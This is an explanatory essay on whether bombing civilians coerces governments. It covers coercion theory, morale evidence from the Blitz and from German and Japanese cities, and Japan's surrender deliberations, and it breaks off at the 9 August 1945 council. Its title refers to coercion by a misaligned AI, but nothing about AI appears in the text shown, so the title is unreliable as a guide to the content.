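# Does Bombing Civilians Force Governments to Surrender? Strategic Bombing, Japan in 1945 and Coercion by a Misaligned AI

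## What is a punishment campaign, and why was it expected to work?

A punishment campaign is an attempt to make a government give in by hurting its people. The attacker may bomb cities, blockade ports until food runs short, or wreck the power stations and waterworks that civilians depend on, hoping the government will accept its terms rather than endure more harm. Blockades and sieges relied on this principle long before aircraft existed. Since the First World War the usual method has been strategic bombing, which is air attack on a country's cities, economy or leadership rather than its forces in the field. In the Second World War British and American air attacks killed about 593,000 Germans, according to *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942* (Thin, 2008), and 57,143 people died serving in Britain's Bomber Command.

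Influential officers had promised in the 1920s that bombing on this scale, or far less, would end a war in weeks. They based this on a theory, mostly guesswork, about how civilians and governments behave under attack.

### Coercion and destruction

Later writers on the subject mostly start from the distinction that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) between brute force, which takes what you want, and coercion, which makes someone give it to you. An army that destroys the opposing army and occupies the capital uses brute force, because it removes the enemy's ability to resist. Coercion uses threats or limited force to make an opponent choose to comply while it could still resist. The two can look alike on the ground, even in the deaths they cause. In Schelling's example of the American war against the Comanches, hunting them down to exterminate them was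 brute force, while raiding some villages to make the others behave was coercion.

Most wars mix the two. In *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, Karl Mueller, who taught strategy to American air force officers, places attacks on a spectrum between them. He puts Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor near the destructive end because it was meant to cripple Iraq's nuclear programme for a time, whatever Iraq's leaders then thought about it. The American raid on Libya in 1986 sits near the other end because it barely affected Libya's capabilities and was meant to influence its decisions.

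Punishment is one way to coerce a government. The coercer hurts or threatens civilians and what they live on, to make resisting worse than giving in. In February 1942, for example, the Royal Air Force ordered Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of its bombing.

Denial makes the opponent's military plan fail, so that resistance looks pointless. In 1972 North Vietnam switched from guerrilla warfare to a large conventional invasion of the South, and American aircraft working with the South Vietnamese army stopped it. North Vietnam then negotiated and halted its operations in the South for several years. The political scientist Robert Pape treats this as denial because the 1972 bombing killed fewer civilians than the 1965 to 1968 bombing, which had achieved nothing.

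A decapitation campaign attacks leaders and their means of command to bring down or paralyse a government. Pape's *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) describes how the United States tried this in Afghanistan in October 2001. A month of strikes on the Taliban leadership's command sites failed to kill Mullah Omar or any other top leader, and the Taliban's front lines collapsed only after the United States began bombing the troops holding them.

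Denial is hard to separate from simply fighting to win, because a coercer usually has to start beating an enemy to convince it that it will lose. Mueller distinguishes punishment, which relies on the target's fear of future pain, from denial, which relies on its hopelessness. He also points out that if the enemy refuses to give in, an attacker who has been pursuing denial is at least closer to winning outright, whereas one who has relied purely on punishment has gained nothing.

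### From bombs to surrender

In a 2022 essay in the online series *Collections*, a military historian traces the early enthusiasm for punishment to officers who wanted never to repeat the trench stalemate of 1914–18. Armies could block each other on the ground, but bombers could fly over them and strike the country behind the front.

The Italian officer Giulio Douhet gave the fullest account of what would happen next in *The Command of the Air* (Douhet, 1921). He imagined a single bombing unit dropping about 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs on a city centre, over an area about 500 metres across. Explosions would come first, then fires, then gas that kept rescuers away. By the next day the life of the city would have stopped. The same could happen to 10, 20 or 50 cities at once, and as the news reached places not yet hit, nobody there could keep order or keep the factories running.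 People would flee to the countryside, and soon they would "rise up and demand an end to the war", before their army and navy had finished mobilising. By 1928 Douhet predicted that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month. He thought such wars might be more humane than earlier ones because they would be so short.

The leading believer in Britain was Hugh Trenchard, who commanded the Royal Flying Corps in the First World War and then led the new Royal Air Force. He argued that air raids might affect public opinion to the "point of disarming the Government", as quoted in *Airpower in 20th Century*. He also asserted that the moral effect of bombing outweighed the material effect by twenty to one, but Venable, in *#BookReview*, can find no visible basis for that ratio.

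Set out as premises, the theory looks like this:

1. Enough bombers get through, and carry enough, to devastate cities. Loss rates and damage surveys can test this.
2. Devastation breaks morale, the willingness and capacity of civilians to go on working and sacrificing for the war. If so, attendance at work and output should fall in bombed towns, and should fall further as the bombing gets heavier.
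3. Demoralised civilians turn on their own government. They might instead direct their anger at the enemy, or be too tired and too busy finding food to do anything political. Douhet needs strikes, riots or mass demands for peace.
4. The government yields to them. It could also arrest them. Here the evidence lies in cabinet papers and diaries, which show what ministers feared when they decided.

Douhet's argument works only if every one of these steps holds. Even if each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all of them would hold only about one time in four.

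The theorists had little evidence. Douhet cited a panic at Brescia, where a mourner at the funeral of bombing victims mistook a bird for an enemy aircraft. The British had the German raids on London, especially those by large Gotha bombers on 13 June and 7 July 1917. Robertson (1998) writes in *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars* that the public was alarmed and angry, the government panicked, and many politicians believed the country's will would crumble if the raids went on. Yet the episode supports only the first half of the theorists' argument, that bombing would frighten the public and put pressure on the government. The public wanted better air defence, and the government reorganised its air services into the Royal Air Force rather than asking Germany for terms.

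Trenchard conceded in a memorandum of August 1919 that the fighting had stopped too early for firm conclusions about independent air operations. The confidence of later years had other sources. One was imperial policing, in which British aircraft bombed lightly armed tribes that could not shoot back, a poor guide to war against an industrial state. Another was airmen's interest in their own careers, since, as *Collections* notes, only the claim that bombers could win wars by themselves could justify an air force separate from the army and navy.

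### Pain still to come

A government may also surrender without an uprising, because it cares about its people's suffering or about what will be left of the country. Schelling observed that hurting people gains the attacker nothing directly and can only give someone a reason to act to avoid more harm. "The power to hurt is bargaining power", and it works best when held in reserve. A government concedes to prevent further violence, since conceding can save a city that has not yet burned but cannot undo the deaths from earlier raids. The victim must therefore know what the attacker wants and believe that complying will make the harm stop.

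This conflicts with Douhet's advice to inflict the greatest damage in the shortest time, because an attacker who destroys everything of value at once has nothing left to threaten. Pape (1996) goes further in *Bombing to Win*, arguing that a campaign that maximises present rather than future suffering should never persuade a rational government to surrender, and would have to work through grief, frustration and anger instead. Douhet partly recognised the problem, since much of the panic he imagined breaks out in cities that have not been bombed.

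Schelling also noticed that the people who suffer in a punishment campaign are mostly not the people who decide whether to surrender. During the early raids on London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. They experienced the bombs as pure violence, something to run from, while Churchill saw them as a cause of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go. A few casualties were not going to coerce him. The theory therefore has to explain how civilians' suffering would affect the government's decision.

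### Pape's decision rule

Pape reduced the government's choice to one line:

R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

- R is the value of continued resistance to the target government.
- B is the potential benefit of resisting, usually control of some territory.
- p(B) is the probability of obtaining that benefit by continuing to resist.
- C is the potential cost of resisting.
- p(C) is the probability of having to bear that cost.

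The target concedes when R falls below zero, that is, when the expected costs of fighting on exceed the expected benefits. *The Mechanism for Strategic Coercion* (Sullivan, 1995), an American officer's study of the theory, states the same condition.

Pape then asks which of these terms an attacker can change. He thinks B is nearly fixed, because attachment to territory comes from nationalism and fear of rivals, and an enemy can't talk people out of either. During a war, p(C) is usually high already, because people expect the bombers to return. That leaves C, which punishment tries to raise, and p(B), which denial tries to lower.

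Suppose a government values the territory at stake at 100, gives itself an even chance of keeping it, and is certain it will suffer costs of 40. Then R = 100 × 0.5 − 40 × 1 = 10, and it fights on. If heavier bombing raises C to 45, R drops to 5, and it still fights on. If C stays at 40 but defeats at the front cut p(B) to 0.3, R becomes 30 − 40 = −10, and the government concedes.

These numbers slightly favour denial. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 is a cut of 40 per cent, while going from 40 to 45 is a rise of only an eighth. Had the bombing also raised C by 40 per cent, to 56, R would have been −6 and punishment would have worked. So the formula itself favours neither strategy. To conclude that punishing civilians has rarely if ever won concessions, Pape also has to claim that conventional bombs cannot raise C enough and that governments will put up with a great deal of civilian suffering for important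 territory.

That tolerance makes punishment harder. If the leaders in the example count civilian losses at only a quarter of their value, and all the costs are civilian, then R = 50 − C/4. C must then exceed 200, five times the original 40, before punishment alone works. Denial also becomes harder, because a cost of 40 now counts as only 10, so p(B) must fall below 0.1. But military failure can reduce p(B) to zero, at which point any cost is too much, while an attacker may not be able to raise C to 200.

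The rule sets the value of complying at zero. Mueller's longer inequality puts the benefits and costs of compliance on the other side of the comparison. If surrender is worth −20 to the government in the example, it will hold out until R falls below −20, so the collapse of p(B) to 0.3 is no longer enough to make it surrender. Pape's formula omits this, but he accepts in his text that states facing genocide, or the destruction of their institutions, may refuse to surrender however hopeless the war. The rule also assigns R to "the state", as though it were a single decision-maker. Sullivan compares Pape's theory with a rival account by Joseph Engelbrecht, in which decisions to end a war result from conflict and compromise among officials who want different things.

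### What counts as success

By Pape's standard, coercion succeeds when the target concedes while it still has organised forces that could seriously impede the attacker. It fails if the attacker gives up first, if the attacks go on without result, or if the attacker imposes its terms on an enemy that can no longer fight. The Allies defeated Germany but failed to coerce it, because by early May 1945 the German government could not organise any concerted resistance. Italy's surrender in September 1943 counts as a success because the Allies held only a small part of its mainland at the time. Pape rates a surrender long before defeat as an outstanding success and one on the eve of defeat as a minor success. Schelling defined coercion more broadly, to include the bargaining between victor and vanquished after the fighting is decided. Pape objects that threats nearly always work by then, and that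 the attacker has already suffered the full losses of winning the war.

Mueller adds that coercion succeeds only if the target complies because of the coercive pressure. If the target would have given in anyway, the coercion was irrelevant, neither a success nor a failure. This test is hard to apply because governments under bombardment are usually losing battles, allies and supplies at the same time, which makes it difficult to tell what caused a surrender.

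## What did city bombing do to morale in Britain, Germany and Japan?

Between 1940 and 1945, Britain, Germany and Japan all suffered the kind of bombing that Douhet and Trenchard had described. The record lets us check the first two premises of their theory, that bombers would get through in strength and that the devastation would break civilian morale. It also gives some evidence on whether demoralised people turned on their own governments.

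### The Blitz

Germany began heavy raids on London and other large British cities in the autumn of 1940. In the year to July 1941 the raids killed 41,000 people, seriously injured about as many and left a million homeless, according to *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth 2025). Electricity consumption in a city, a rough gauge of economic activity, fell by 10 to 25 per cent after a raid and nearly always returned to normal within ten days, though Coventry took six weeks. British war production still rose in both 1940 and 1941. The raids had a more lasting effect on the workforce, since by 1941 air-raid precautions and the emergency services occupied about 700,000 full-time workers and 1.5 million part-timers.

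Harrison and Voth find little or no evidence that morale crumbled. People grumbled in the shelters, but they still expected victory and turned up for work. No popular movement pressed the government to seek terms. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) mentions that the raids may even have raised support for the government.

Over the whole war, the Allies dropped more than 25 times as many tons of bombs on Germany as Germany dropped on Britain, so a believer in bombing could argue that Britain was never bombed heavily enough. Douhet could hardly have argued this, since he had expected 300 tons to be enough.

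### The bombing of German cities

The first premise took years to come true over Germany. The Royal Air Force found that it lost too many aircraft in daylight raids and that at night its crews could hit nothing smaller than a town. For most of 1941 and 1942 it lost an aircraft for roughly every 50 tons of bombs it delivered. In 1944 long-range fighters began to escort the daylight raids and wore down the German fighter force, and by that autumn the British were delivering almost 500 tons per aircraft lost. Harrison and Voth estimate that the Allies dropped an average of 7,000 tons a quarter up to early 1943, more than 50,000 a quarter over the following year, and 225,000 a quarter from the spring of 1944.

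Hamburg came closest to the catastrophe Douhet had imagined. Over three nights in late July and early August 1943, British bombers destroyed about a third of its houses, and the city lost the equivalent of 1.8 months of industrial production. Adena and colleagues put the dead at 40,000, while the 1945 summary report of the American inquiry into the bombing (United States Strategic Bombing Survey 1987) gives German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, warned Hitler that more attacks like these might bring the war to a rapid end. For several months secret police reports described a widespread belief that the war was lost and the Nazi leadership had to go, but this mood then passed.

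Estimates of total deaths from bombing in Germany vary by about a factor of two. The lowest, 305,000 civilians, comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). Adena and colleagues give 360,000, and a popular history, *How Effective Was Allied Bombing Against Germany in WWII?* (Mishan, 2026), gives about 500,000. Thin gives the highest figure, 593,000. The Survey's number is probably too low because it leaves out police, soldiers, foreign workers and concentration camp prisoners, and because it relies on interviews with survivors, which would miss families in which everyone died.

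Those interviews are the main evidence on German morale. In June and July 1945 the Survey's staff questioned 3,711 civilians in 34 towns in the American, British and French occupation zones. Some of the towns had not been bombed, while others had been hit by tens of thousands of tons of bombs. Every third person who had lived through bombing got a questionnaire that asked directly about air raids. Everyone else got one that asked general questions about the war and left bombing until near the end, so that people would not know what the interviewer wanted to learn.

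Bombing was the greatest hardship of the war for civilians according to 91 per cent of respondents, and 88 per cent of those in towns that had not been bombed. Looking back, 77 per cent said that by January 1944 they had come to regard the war as lost. Some 58 per cent said they had reached a point where they did not want to go on with the war, and 24 per cent said they never had. More than half said they had been ready to accept unconditional surrender, 57 per cent in bombed towns and 51 per cent in unbombed ones.

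Military defeats such as Stalingrad and North Africa evidently did more than bombing to persuade Germans that they would lose. On the general questionnaire, 48 per cent gave military reverses as the reason they came to believe this, 24 per cent gave Allied superiority and only 15 per cent gave air raids. The last figure understates the effect of bombing, because seeing Allied aircraft cross the country unopposed must have contributed to the belief in Allied superiority.

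The second premise also implies that morale should keep falling as the bombing gets heavier. The Survey sorted its towns by tonnage, with these results:

| Answers from German civilians (United States Strategic Bombing Survey) | No bombing | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tons of bombs per town | 0 | 500 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| High morale, on a composite index | 56% | 51% | 42% | 44% |
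| Believed leaders wanted what was best for them | 62% | 52% | 44% | 48% |
| Listened to Allied broadcasts | 27% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Days off work in 1944 | 17 | 22 | 21 | 24 |

The share of people with high morale fell by 14 points as bombing increased from nothing to 6,000 tons, but another 24,000 tons lowered it no further. Even in "lightly" bombed towns, which had taken more than Douhet's 300 tons, half the people still had high morale.

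The Survey offered two explanations for why the effect levelled off. People with the worst morale tended to leave the heavily bombed cities, and those who stayed became apathetic, which made them easier to control. It found little support for the popular idea that bombing stiffened resistance by making people angry at the enemy. If the first explanation is right, the last column of the table may leave out the most demoralised people. Personal loss had a steadier effect. Among people who had suffered an injury or a casualty in the immediate family, 35 per cent had high morale, against 59 per cent of those whom the raids had not affected in any of the ways the Survey counted.

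Lower morale reduced the amount of work people did. In September 1944, German armaments plants lost 16.6 per cent of their planned hours, and managers attributed 4.5 percentage points of that directly to air raids. Eleven British war plants lost 7.4 per cent in the spring of 1941, though the German figure includes holidays. German plant officials also reported that workers got less done per hour, and the Survey used their estimates to put that loss at 10 per cent or more.

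Yet German war production roughly tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944. Harrison and Voth point out that the official index exaggerated Speer's success, but much of the growth was real. The economy had unused capacity, and by 1944 one civilian worker in five was a foreigner. Bombing kept output below what it might have been. Harrison and Voth add that the regime limited what it took from civilians for fear of damaging morale, and that war production began to decline once civilians could give no more. Morale could therefore constrain the German war effort even without strikes.

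### The firebombing of Japan

From June 1944, American bombers attacked Japanese industry with high explosives from high altitude, but achieved comparatively little. In March 1945 they switched to large, low-level incendiary raids on the big cities. The first struck Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March, and the raids on the capital that month set off a mass flight from the cities. In June the bombers moved on to provincial cities. By August they had destroyed on average 43 per cent of Japan's 68 largest cities, and more than 8.5 million people, a quarter of the urban population, had fled.

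Japan's death toll is even less certain than Germany's. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947) gives two estimates: about 330,000 dead and 475,000 injured from Japanese official sources, somewhat corrected, and about 900,000 dead and 1.3 million injured from the Survey's own interviews. Official counts may miss people if the fires also killed their neighbours and destroyed local records. Interviews can count the same death several times if several relatives report it. The lower figure seems safer, but if the interview sample can be wrong about deaths by a factor of nearly three, its other percentages also call for caution.

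The Survey interviewed about 3,150 Japanese civilians between 10 November and 29 December 1945. As in Germany, interviewers asked about bombing late in the interview. When asked whether they had ever begun to doubt that Japan would win, 34 per cent said they had because of the air attack, 28 per cent because of military losses, and 5 per cent because of shortages of food and other goods. Eleven per cent said they had never doubted victory.

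The researchers also asked whether people had ever felt that they personally could not go on with the war. Twenty-eight per cent said they had never reached that point, so at most 72 per cent had. Air attack was again the most common reason, but about three times as many people mentioned shortages as had done so when explaining their doubts about victory. Even among those who still thought Japan had a chance of winning decisively, 43 per cent were unwilling to carry on themselves.

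It's hard to say how much of this despair the bombs caused, as the Survey itself admitted. People in heavily bombed cities had only slightly lower morale than people elsewhere. The Survey took this to mean that evacuees and the sight of bombers overhead had spread the effects of bombing through the whole country. That is plausible for a small country, but morale would also have been similar everywhere if hunger and defeat had been the main causes of despair. Rice imports had fallen by half in 1943 and had virtually stopped by 1945. News of the loss of Saipan in July 1944 had shaken confidence before the regular raids began.

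Bombing seems to have reduced Japanese output mainly by making people less able to work. About three in five members of the labour force admitted missing at least a day of work during the war months of 1945, and about two in five had missed more than 14 days. They most often gave sickness as the reason, followed by the need to provide for their families and then by damaged factories, disrupted transport and lack of materials. Workers with the highest morale missed the least work, but the Survey found no relation between morale and attendance among the rest.

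### How far to trust the Survey

Nearly every percentage above comes from one organisation, which surveyed Germans within three months of their country's defeat and Japanese people three to four months after theirs. People who know they lost a war may well remember doubting victory earlier than they actually did.

The respondents were also talking to the occupier. In Germany the interviewers were mostly American social scientists, with some army intelligence interrogators. In Japan they were Americans of Japanese ancestry. Respondents there came from ration-board lists, and an American navy language officer visited them to make the appointment and then escorted them to the interview. The setting did not encourage people to admit they had supported the war. A quarter of the Japanese respondents gave no answer when asked how they had felt about Americans.

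The answers also depended on how people were questioned. On the questionnaire about air raids, 43 per cent of Germans said they had lost hope of victory when the raids did not stop. On the general questionnaire, 15 per cent gave air raids as their reason for thinking the war lost. The questions were not identical, but much of the gap probably arose because the first group had been talking about bombs for half an hour.

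The Survey knew about these problems. It warned that its totals were probably too high, because Germans would want Americans to think they had not been committed to the war, so it relied on differences between bombed and unbombed towns. People in both had the same reason to shade their answers, so comparing them reduces that bias. But the comparison doesn't account for the bombers having targeted large industrial cities, where workers already disliked the Nazis. Wartime documents that were not written for Americans provide better support. Nazi security officials reported in March 1944 that morale in the Munich region was the worst since the war began, and in April 1945 Japan's official news agency told the government that finding food wearied people more than the enemy did.

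Army airmen and the Survey's social scientists also had an interest in what it found. The Secretary of War set up the Survey in November 1944 to study the air attack on Germany, and its mission included providing a basis for planning the future American armed forces. The airmen were then campaigning for a service of their own, which Congress granted in 1947, the year both morale studies appeared. The social scientists' report on German morale argues that if commanders had used survey research during the war, the effect on morale might have been "perhaps even crucial".

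The Survey is still useful evidence. An organisation intent on promoting air power is unlikely to have published the finding that the last 24,000 tons of bombs dropped on a German city did not lower morale further. The Survey's broad judgements, such as the claim that Japan would have surrendered in 1945 even without the atomic bombs, deserve more suspicion than its tables. Some of it was also written very quickly. Gabriel Almond, who drafted the report on the German opposition, recalls in Almond and Kraus (1999) that the team gathered to write it in mid-July 1945, barely ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

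### Opposition under the bombs

Discontented Germans had good reason to fear the police and the courts. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one adult in every 1,200 for a political or religious offence, and some 26,000 to 28,000 Germans for refusing to work. *Bad news from the front and from above*, a statistical study of treason trials, finds that defendants were more likely to be sentenced to death in weeks with more military deaths and more bombing raids.

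The United States Strategic Bombing Survey named this terror as the main reason low morale did not turn into action, and also cited habits of obedience and routine. Opposition groups existed in most German cities, but sabotage was rare. Bombing helped these groups by making people more willing to listen to them and by creating ruins where deserters could hide, but it also cut the groups' communications and exhausted their members. One informant in Hamburg reported that raids made workers more hostile to the Nazis but pushed the middle classes closer to them, since victory was their only hope of getting back what they had lost.

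Adena and colleagues tested the link between bombing and resistance using the cases of almost 2,000 people tried for treason in 1943 and 1944, rather than people's memories. The charges covered acts ranging from defeatist remarks to the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. The researchers matched these cases to the bombing of more than 900 towns. A simple comparison would mislead because the Allies chose their targets, so they used changes in the weather, which affected where bombs fell but should not otherwise have affected treason. They also compared towns just inside and just outside the bombers' range.

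Doubling the tonnage on a town raised the number of resistance cases by 4.8 per cent. The researchers concluded that heavier policing after raids did not explain the increase. Bombing also seems to have affected servicemen. Leading German fighter pilots shot down 10 to 30 per cent fewer aircraft a month after raids on their home towns.

So the mechanism Douhet described did exist, but it was weak. From early 1943 to mid-1944, the quarterly tonnage dropped on Germany rose about 32-fold, or five doublings. If the estimated 4.8% increase in resistance cases per doubling held over that whole range, cases would have risen by only about a quarter (1.048⁵ ≈ 1.26). VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII* acknowledges that nothing happened on the scale of 1918. That year, hunger, strikes and military defeat led to revolution without any bombing of this kind.

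In Japan people lost faith in their leaders and blamed them for the raids more often than they blamed the Americans, but they did not organize against their leaders. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey describes people preoccupied with finding food and shelter, and living under a police force they had long feared. Many also dreaded what would follow a surrender. Of the respondents, 68 per cent said they had expected brutality, starvation, enslavement or annihilation if Japan lost.

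The Survey believed that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the end if they had been free to. It may have been right, but these three countries can't show whether despair would lead a democracy to surrender, because morale held in Britain, and Germany and Japan, where people did despair, were police states. Germany's government ignored its people's wish for peace and fought on until Allied armies had overrun the country. Japan's government surrendered before an invasion, when its people were worn out but still obedient. According to the Survey, some Japanese leaders had begun to fear unrest at home. The chief cabinet secretary under Hideki Tojo, prime minister until July 1944, testified that Tojo had hardly thought about civilian morale.

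## How did Japan's leaders decide to surrender in August 1945?

Tojo fell from power in July 1944, soon after American forces took Saipan. His successor, General Kuniaki Koiso, served until April 1945, when Kantaro Suzuki, an elderly retired admiral, became prime minister. Suzuki's government surrendered that August. Historians still argue about what changed its leaders' minds, but they agree on most of the events and their order.

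### Who had to agree

Under the normal rules, Japan could end the war only if all six members of the Supreme War Council agreed. Koiso had set up the council in August 1944. Its members were Suzuki, the prime minister; Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister (a different man from Tojo); General Korechika Anami, the army minister; Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai, the navy minister; and the chiefs of staff, General Yoshijiro Umezu for the army and Admiral Soemu Toyoda for the navy. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) explains that the council worked by general agreement, not majority vote. The full cabinet then had to ratify the council's decision unanimously, so a single minister could block a surrender.

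The army could also bring down a government. It chose its own minister, and if he resigned and the army refused to name another, the cabinet could not continue. Yonai had lost the premiership that way in 1940. Anami opposed the Allied terms to the end but never resigned. He killed himself on the day the war ended, so nobody could ask him why he had stayed. Ministers also feared for their lives. Suzuki, whom mutinous soldiers had shot in 1936, told the Survey that anyone who learned he was seeking peace might try to kill him, so in public he kept calling for a greater war effort.

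Emperor Hirohito stood above the cabinet but normally approved what his ministers had already agreed. His closest adviser, Marquis Koichi Kido, the Lord Keeper of the Privy Seal, kept him informed about politics and sounded out other leaders for him. In principle, a deadlocked council could ask Hirohito to choose between alternatives. The military historian Richard Frank, in the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*, calls it unprecedented when this happened in August 1945, though he mentions one earlier forceful intervention, in 1936, when Hirohito demanded that the army suppress a mutiny.

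Ordinary Japanese people had no say in the decision to surrender. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey judged that their opinions mattered to the leaders "only as a single and subsidiary factor". According to Frank, the leaders were terrified of a future revolution, which they privately called "the domestic situation", and expected the crisis to come in the autumn, around the rice harvest. But no uprising of the kind Douhet predicted had begun.

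The best evidence of what the leaders said to each other dates from 1945. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables in a programme called Magic. Rear Admiral Sokichi Takagi, whom Yonai had put on sick leave so that he could work secretly on ways to end the war, kept a diary. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects many of these documents. Much of the other evidence comes from interrogations and memoirs of people who had reason to protect the emperor or themselves. The Survey could not question Togo, who was awaiting trial, or Anami, and it chose not to interview Hirohito.

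Even honest witnesses could be wrong about the order of events. In *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2007) compares two memoirs by Hisatsune Sakomizu, the chief cabinet secretary and one of the main witnesses. In the 1964 memoir, Sakomizu wrote that he learned of the Soviet declaration of war at about 3 a.m. on 9 August. In the 1973 memoir, he gave the time as about 1 a.m. The journalist who telephoned him with the news remembered doing so at 4 a.m.

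### The two plans of July 1945

By early summer almost everyone on the council knew that Japan could not win. They had two plans for avoiding unconditional surrender.

Ketsu-go was Japan's plan for defending the home islands. Wiley points out in *The Uncertain Summer of 1945*, a history from the American National Security Agency, that the planners never expected it to bring victory. They wanted to make an invasion so bloody that the Americans and British would accept a negotiated peace. The plan was itself an attempt at coercion, aimed at Washington. The planners meant to fight the main battle on Kyushu, the southernmost of the main islands, where the Americans did intend to land on 1 November. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey counted 2.5 million combat-equipped troops and 9,000 kamikaze aircraft in the home islands at the end of the war. Because Japan still had these forces, its surrender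 meets Pape's standard for successful coercion, whichever pressure caused it.

Ketsu-go was a credible threat. Frank and fellow historian Barton Bernstein have argued that American planners were reconsidering the invasion by early August because of the Japanese build-up on Kyushu. They base this on American intelligence reports, some of which Burr reproduces.

The other plan was to ask the Soviet Union, which was still neutral in the Pacific war, to mediate. In May the council had considered Switzerland, Sweden, China and the Vatican as mediators and concluded that all of them would lead to unconditional surrender. Both camps had reasons to approach Moscow. Yonai wanted a mediator, while the army and navy commands wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the war so that they could go on fighting the Americans. Togo doubted that the Soviets would help, but the council unanimously told him to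 try. According to Wiley, Togo was prepared to offer them Port Arthur, Dairen, the railways of southern Manchuria and the northern Kuril Islands.

The council could not agree on what peace terms to propose to the Allies, and its members found it hard even to bring up peace. At a meeting on 6 June, called to discuss how to carry on the war, nobody suggested asking for it. Toyoda later told the Survey that with so many people present "it is difficult for any one member to say that we should". Two days later the six members met in front of the emperor and again kept their real views to themselves.

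Kido then drew up a peace plan of his own. Under it, Japan might give up its conquests and disarm for a time, but no foreign troops would occupy the country. Frank compares these terms to the Treaty of Versailles and sees no chance that the Americans would have agreed to them after Germany had gone to war again. Later in June Hirohito called the six together and told them they needed a plan to end the war as well as one to defend the country.

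In July Togo asked Moscow to receive Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, as the emperor's special envoy. Togo did not know that Stalin had already promised his allies that he would attack Japan. On 13 July the Soviets replied that they could not answer until Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, returned from the Allied conference at Potsdam.

Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, thought the effort hopeless and told Togo so in blunt cables. He wrote that Japan was beaten and that it was "meaningless to prove one's devotion" to the emperor "by wrecking the State". He advised accepting unconditional surrender, provided only that the imperial house survived. Togo refused. In another cable that Burr includes, he told Sato that the emperor was not asking for mediation in "anything like unconditional surrender".

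These cables are hard to reconcile with Konoe's claim to the Survey after the war that Hirohito had secretly instructed him to accept any terms he could get. Hirohito may have told Konoe something he kept from the Foreign Ministry. But the cables deserve more weight because they were written in July 1945, when nobody was yet thinking about how the emperor would look to an occupying army.

### Why the Potsdam Declaration went unanswered

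On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued their surrender terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration. It demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused. The terms included an Allied occupation and trials for war criminals, but did not mention the emperor. An early draft had promised that Japan could keep him, but President Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, removed the promise.

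The omission mattered because both camps in Tokyo wanted above all to preserve the *kokutai*, Japan's "national polity", centred on the emperor. The Allies made their threat clear but gave little assurance (a believable promise that compliance will stop the harm), so Japan's leaders had to guess whether the *kokutai* would survive surrender.

Stalin had not signed the declaration, which encouraged Togo to think that Soviet mediation was still possible. Hasegawa argues that the government put off its decision for this reason. Togo told Sato that Japan was adopting "a policy of careful study" and asked him to find out what the Soviets thought. Suzuki, however, apparently told journalists that Japan could only ignore the declaration, using the word *mokusatsu*. This was the only answer the Americans knew of.

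The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, relying on later testimony, reported that Suzuki, Togo and Yonai believed Japan must accept the declaration at once. Togo's cables show no such urgency. On 2 August he was still telling Sato that it was difficult to settle on concrete peace terms "all at once". Sato replied that if the government and the military dawdled, all Japan would be "reduced to ashes".

### 6 to 8 August

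On the morning of 6 August an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, immediately killing at least 70,000 people. Leaders in Tokyo heard that day that something terrible had happened in Hiroshima, and learned on 7 August that Truman was calling it an atomic bomb. The army would not accept this without an investigation. Senior naval officers conceded that it might be true but doubted that the Americans had more such bombs, or that any others would be as powerful. Frank explains that they knew from Japan's own atomic programme how hard it was to produce the material for a bomb.

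The cabinet met on the afternoon of 7 August. It decided to send investigators to Hiroshima and, according to Sakomizu's memoirs, to protest through the Red Cross that the weapon was illegal. According to an account that the Foreign Ministry compiled after the war, Togo urged his colleagues to accept the Potsdam terms, but Hasegawa traces this claim to Sakomizu's postwar testimony and notes that Togo's memoirs do not mention it. A surviving telegram shows that after the meeting Togo told Sato that the situation was becoming more pressing and that Sato must get the Soviet reply immediately.

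Togo met the emperor on 8 August (in the morning according to Hasegawa, in the afternoon according to Frank). By Togo's account, Hirohito said that such a weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war, and that the war must end as soon as possible. Historians dispute whether he meant accepting the Potsdam Declaration or pressing harder for Soviet mediation. Togo and Suzuki agreed to call the Supreme War Council, but it could not meet until the next morning because some of its military members had other engagements. Takagi's diary for 8 August shows the hardliners still firmly in control. It also records that Suzuki annoyed Yonai by speaking forcefully against surrender.

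At 5 p.m. that day in Moscow, which was 11 p.m. in Tokyo, Sato finally saw Molotov. He expected an answer about Konoe's visit, but Molotov handed him a declaration of war. Shortly after midnight, Soviet forces invaded Manchuria, the part of north-eastern China that Japan controlled. Sato's telegram reporting the declaration never left Moscow, and the Japanese government heard the news from a press agency at about 4 a.m. on 9 August. Army intelligence officers had warned of an attack, but their superiors had preferred to believe it would not come so soon.

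### 9 August

The Supreme War Council met that morning; the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey gives the time as 10 a.m. For the first time its members discussed actual terms for ending the war. All of them were now willing to end it on some terms, and all of them wanted to protect the emperor. They disagreed about what else to demand:

| Condition for accepting the Potsdam Declaration | Who backed it |
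|---|---|
| The emperor keeps his position | All six |
| The Allies do not occupy Japan | Anami, Umezu, Toyoda |
| Japan disarms its own forces | Anami, Umezu, Toyoda |
| Japan conducts any war crimes trials itself | Anami, Umezu, Toyoda |
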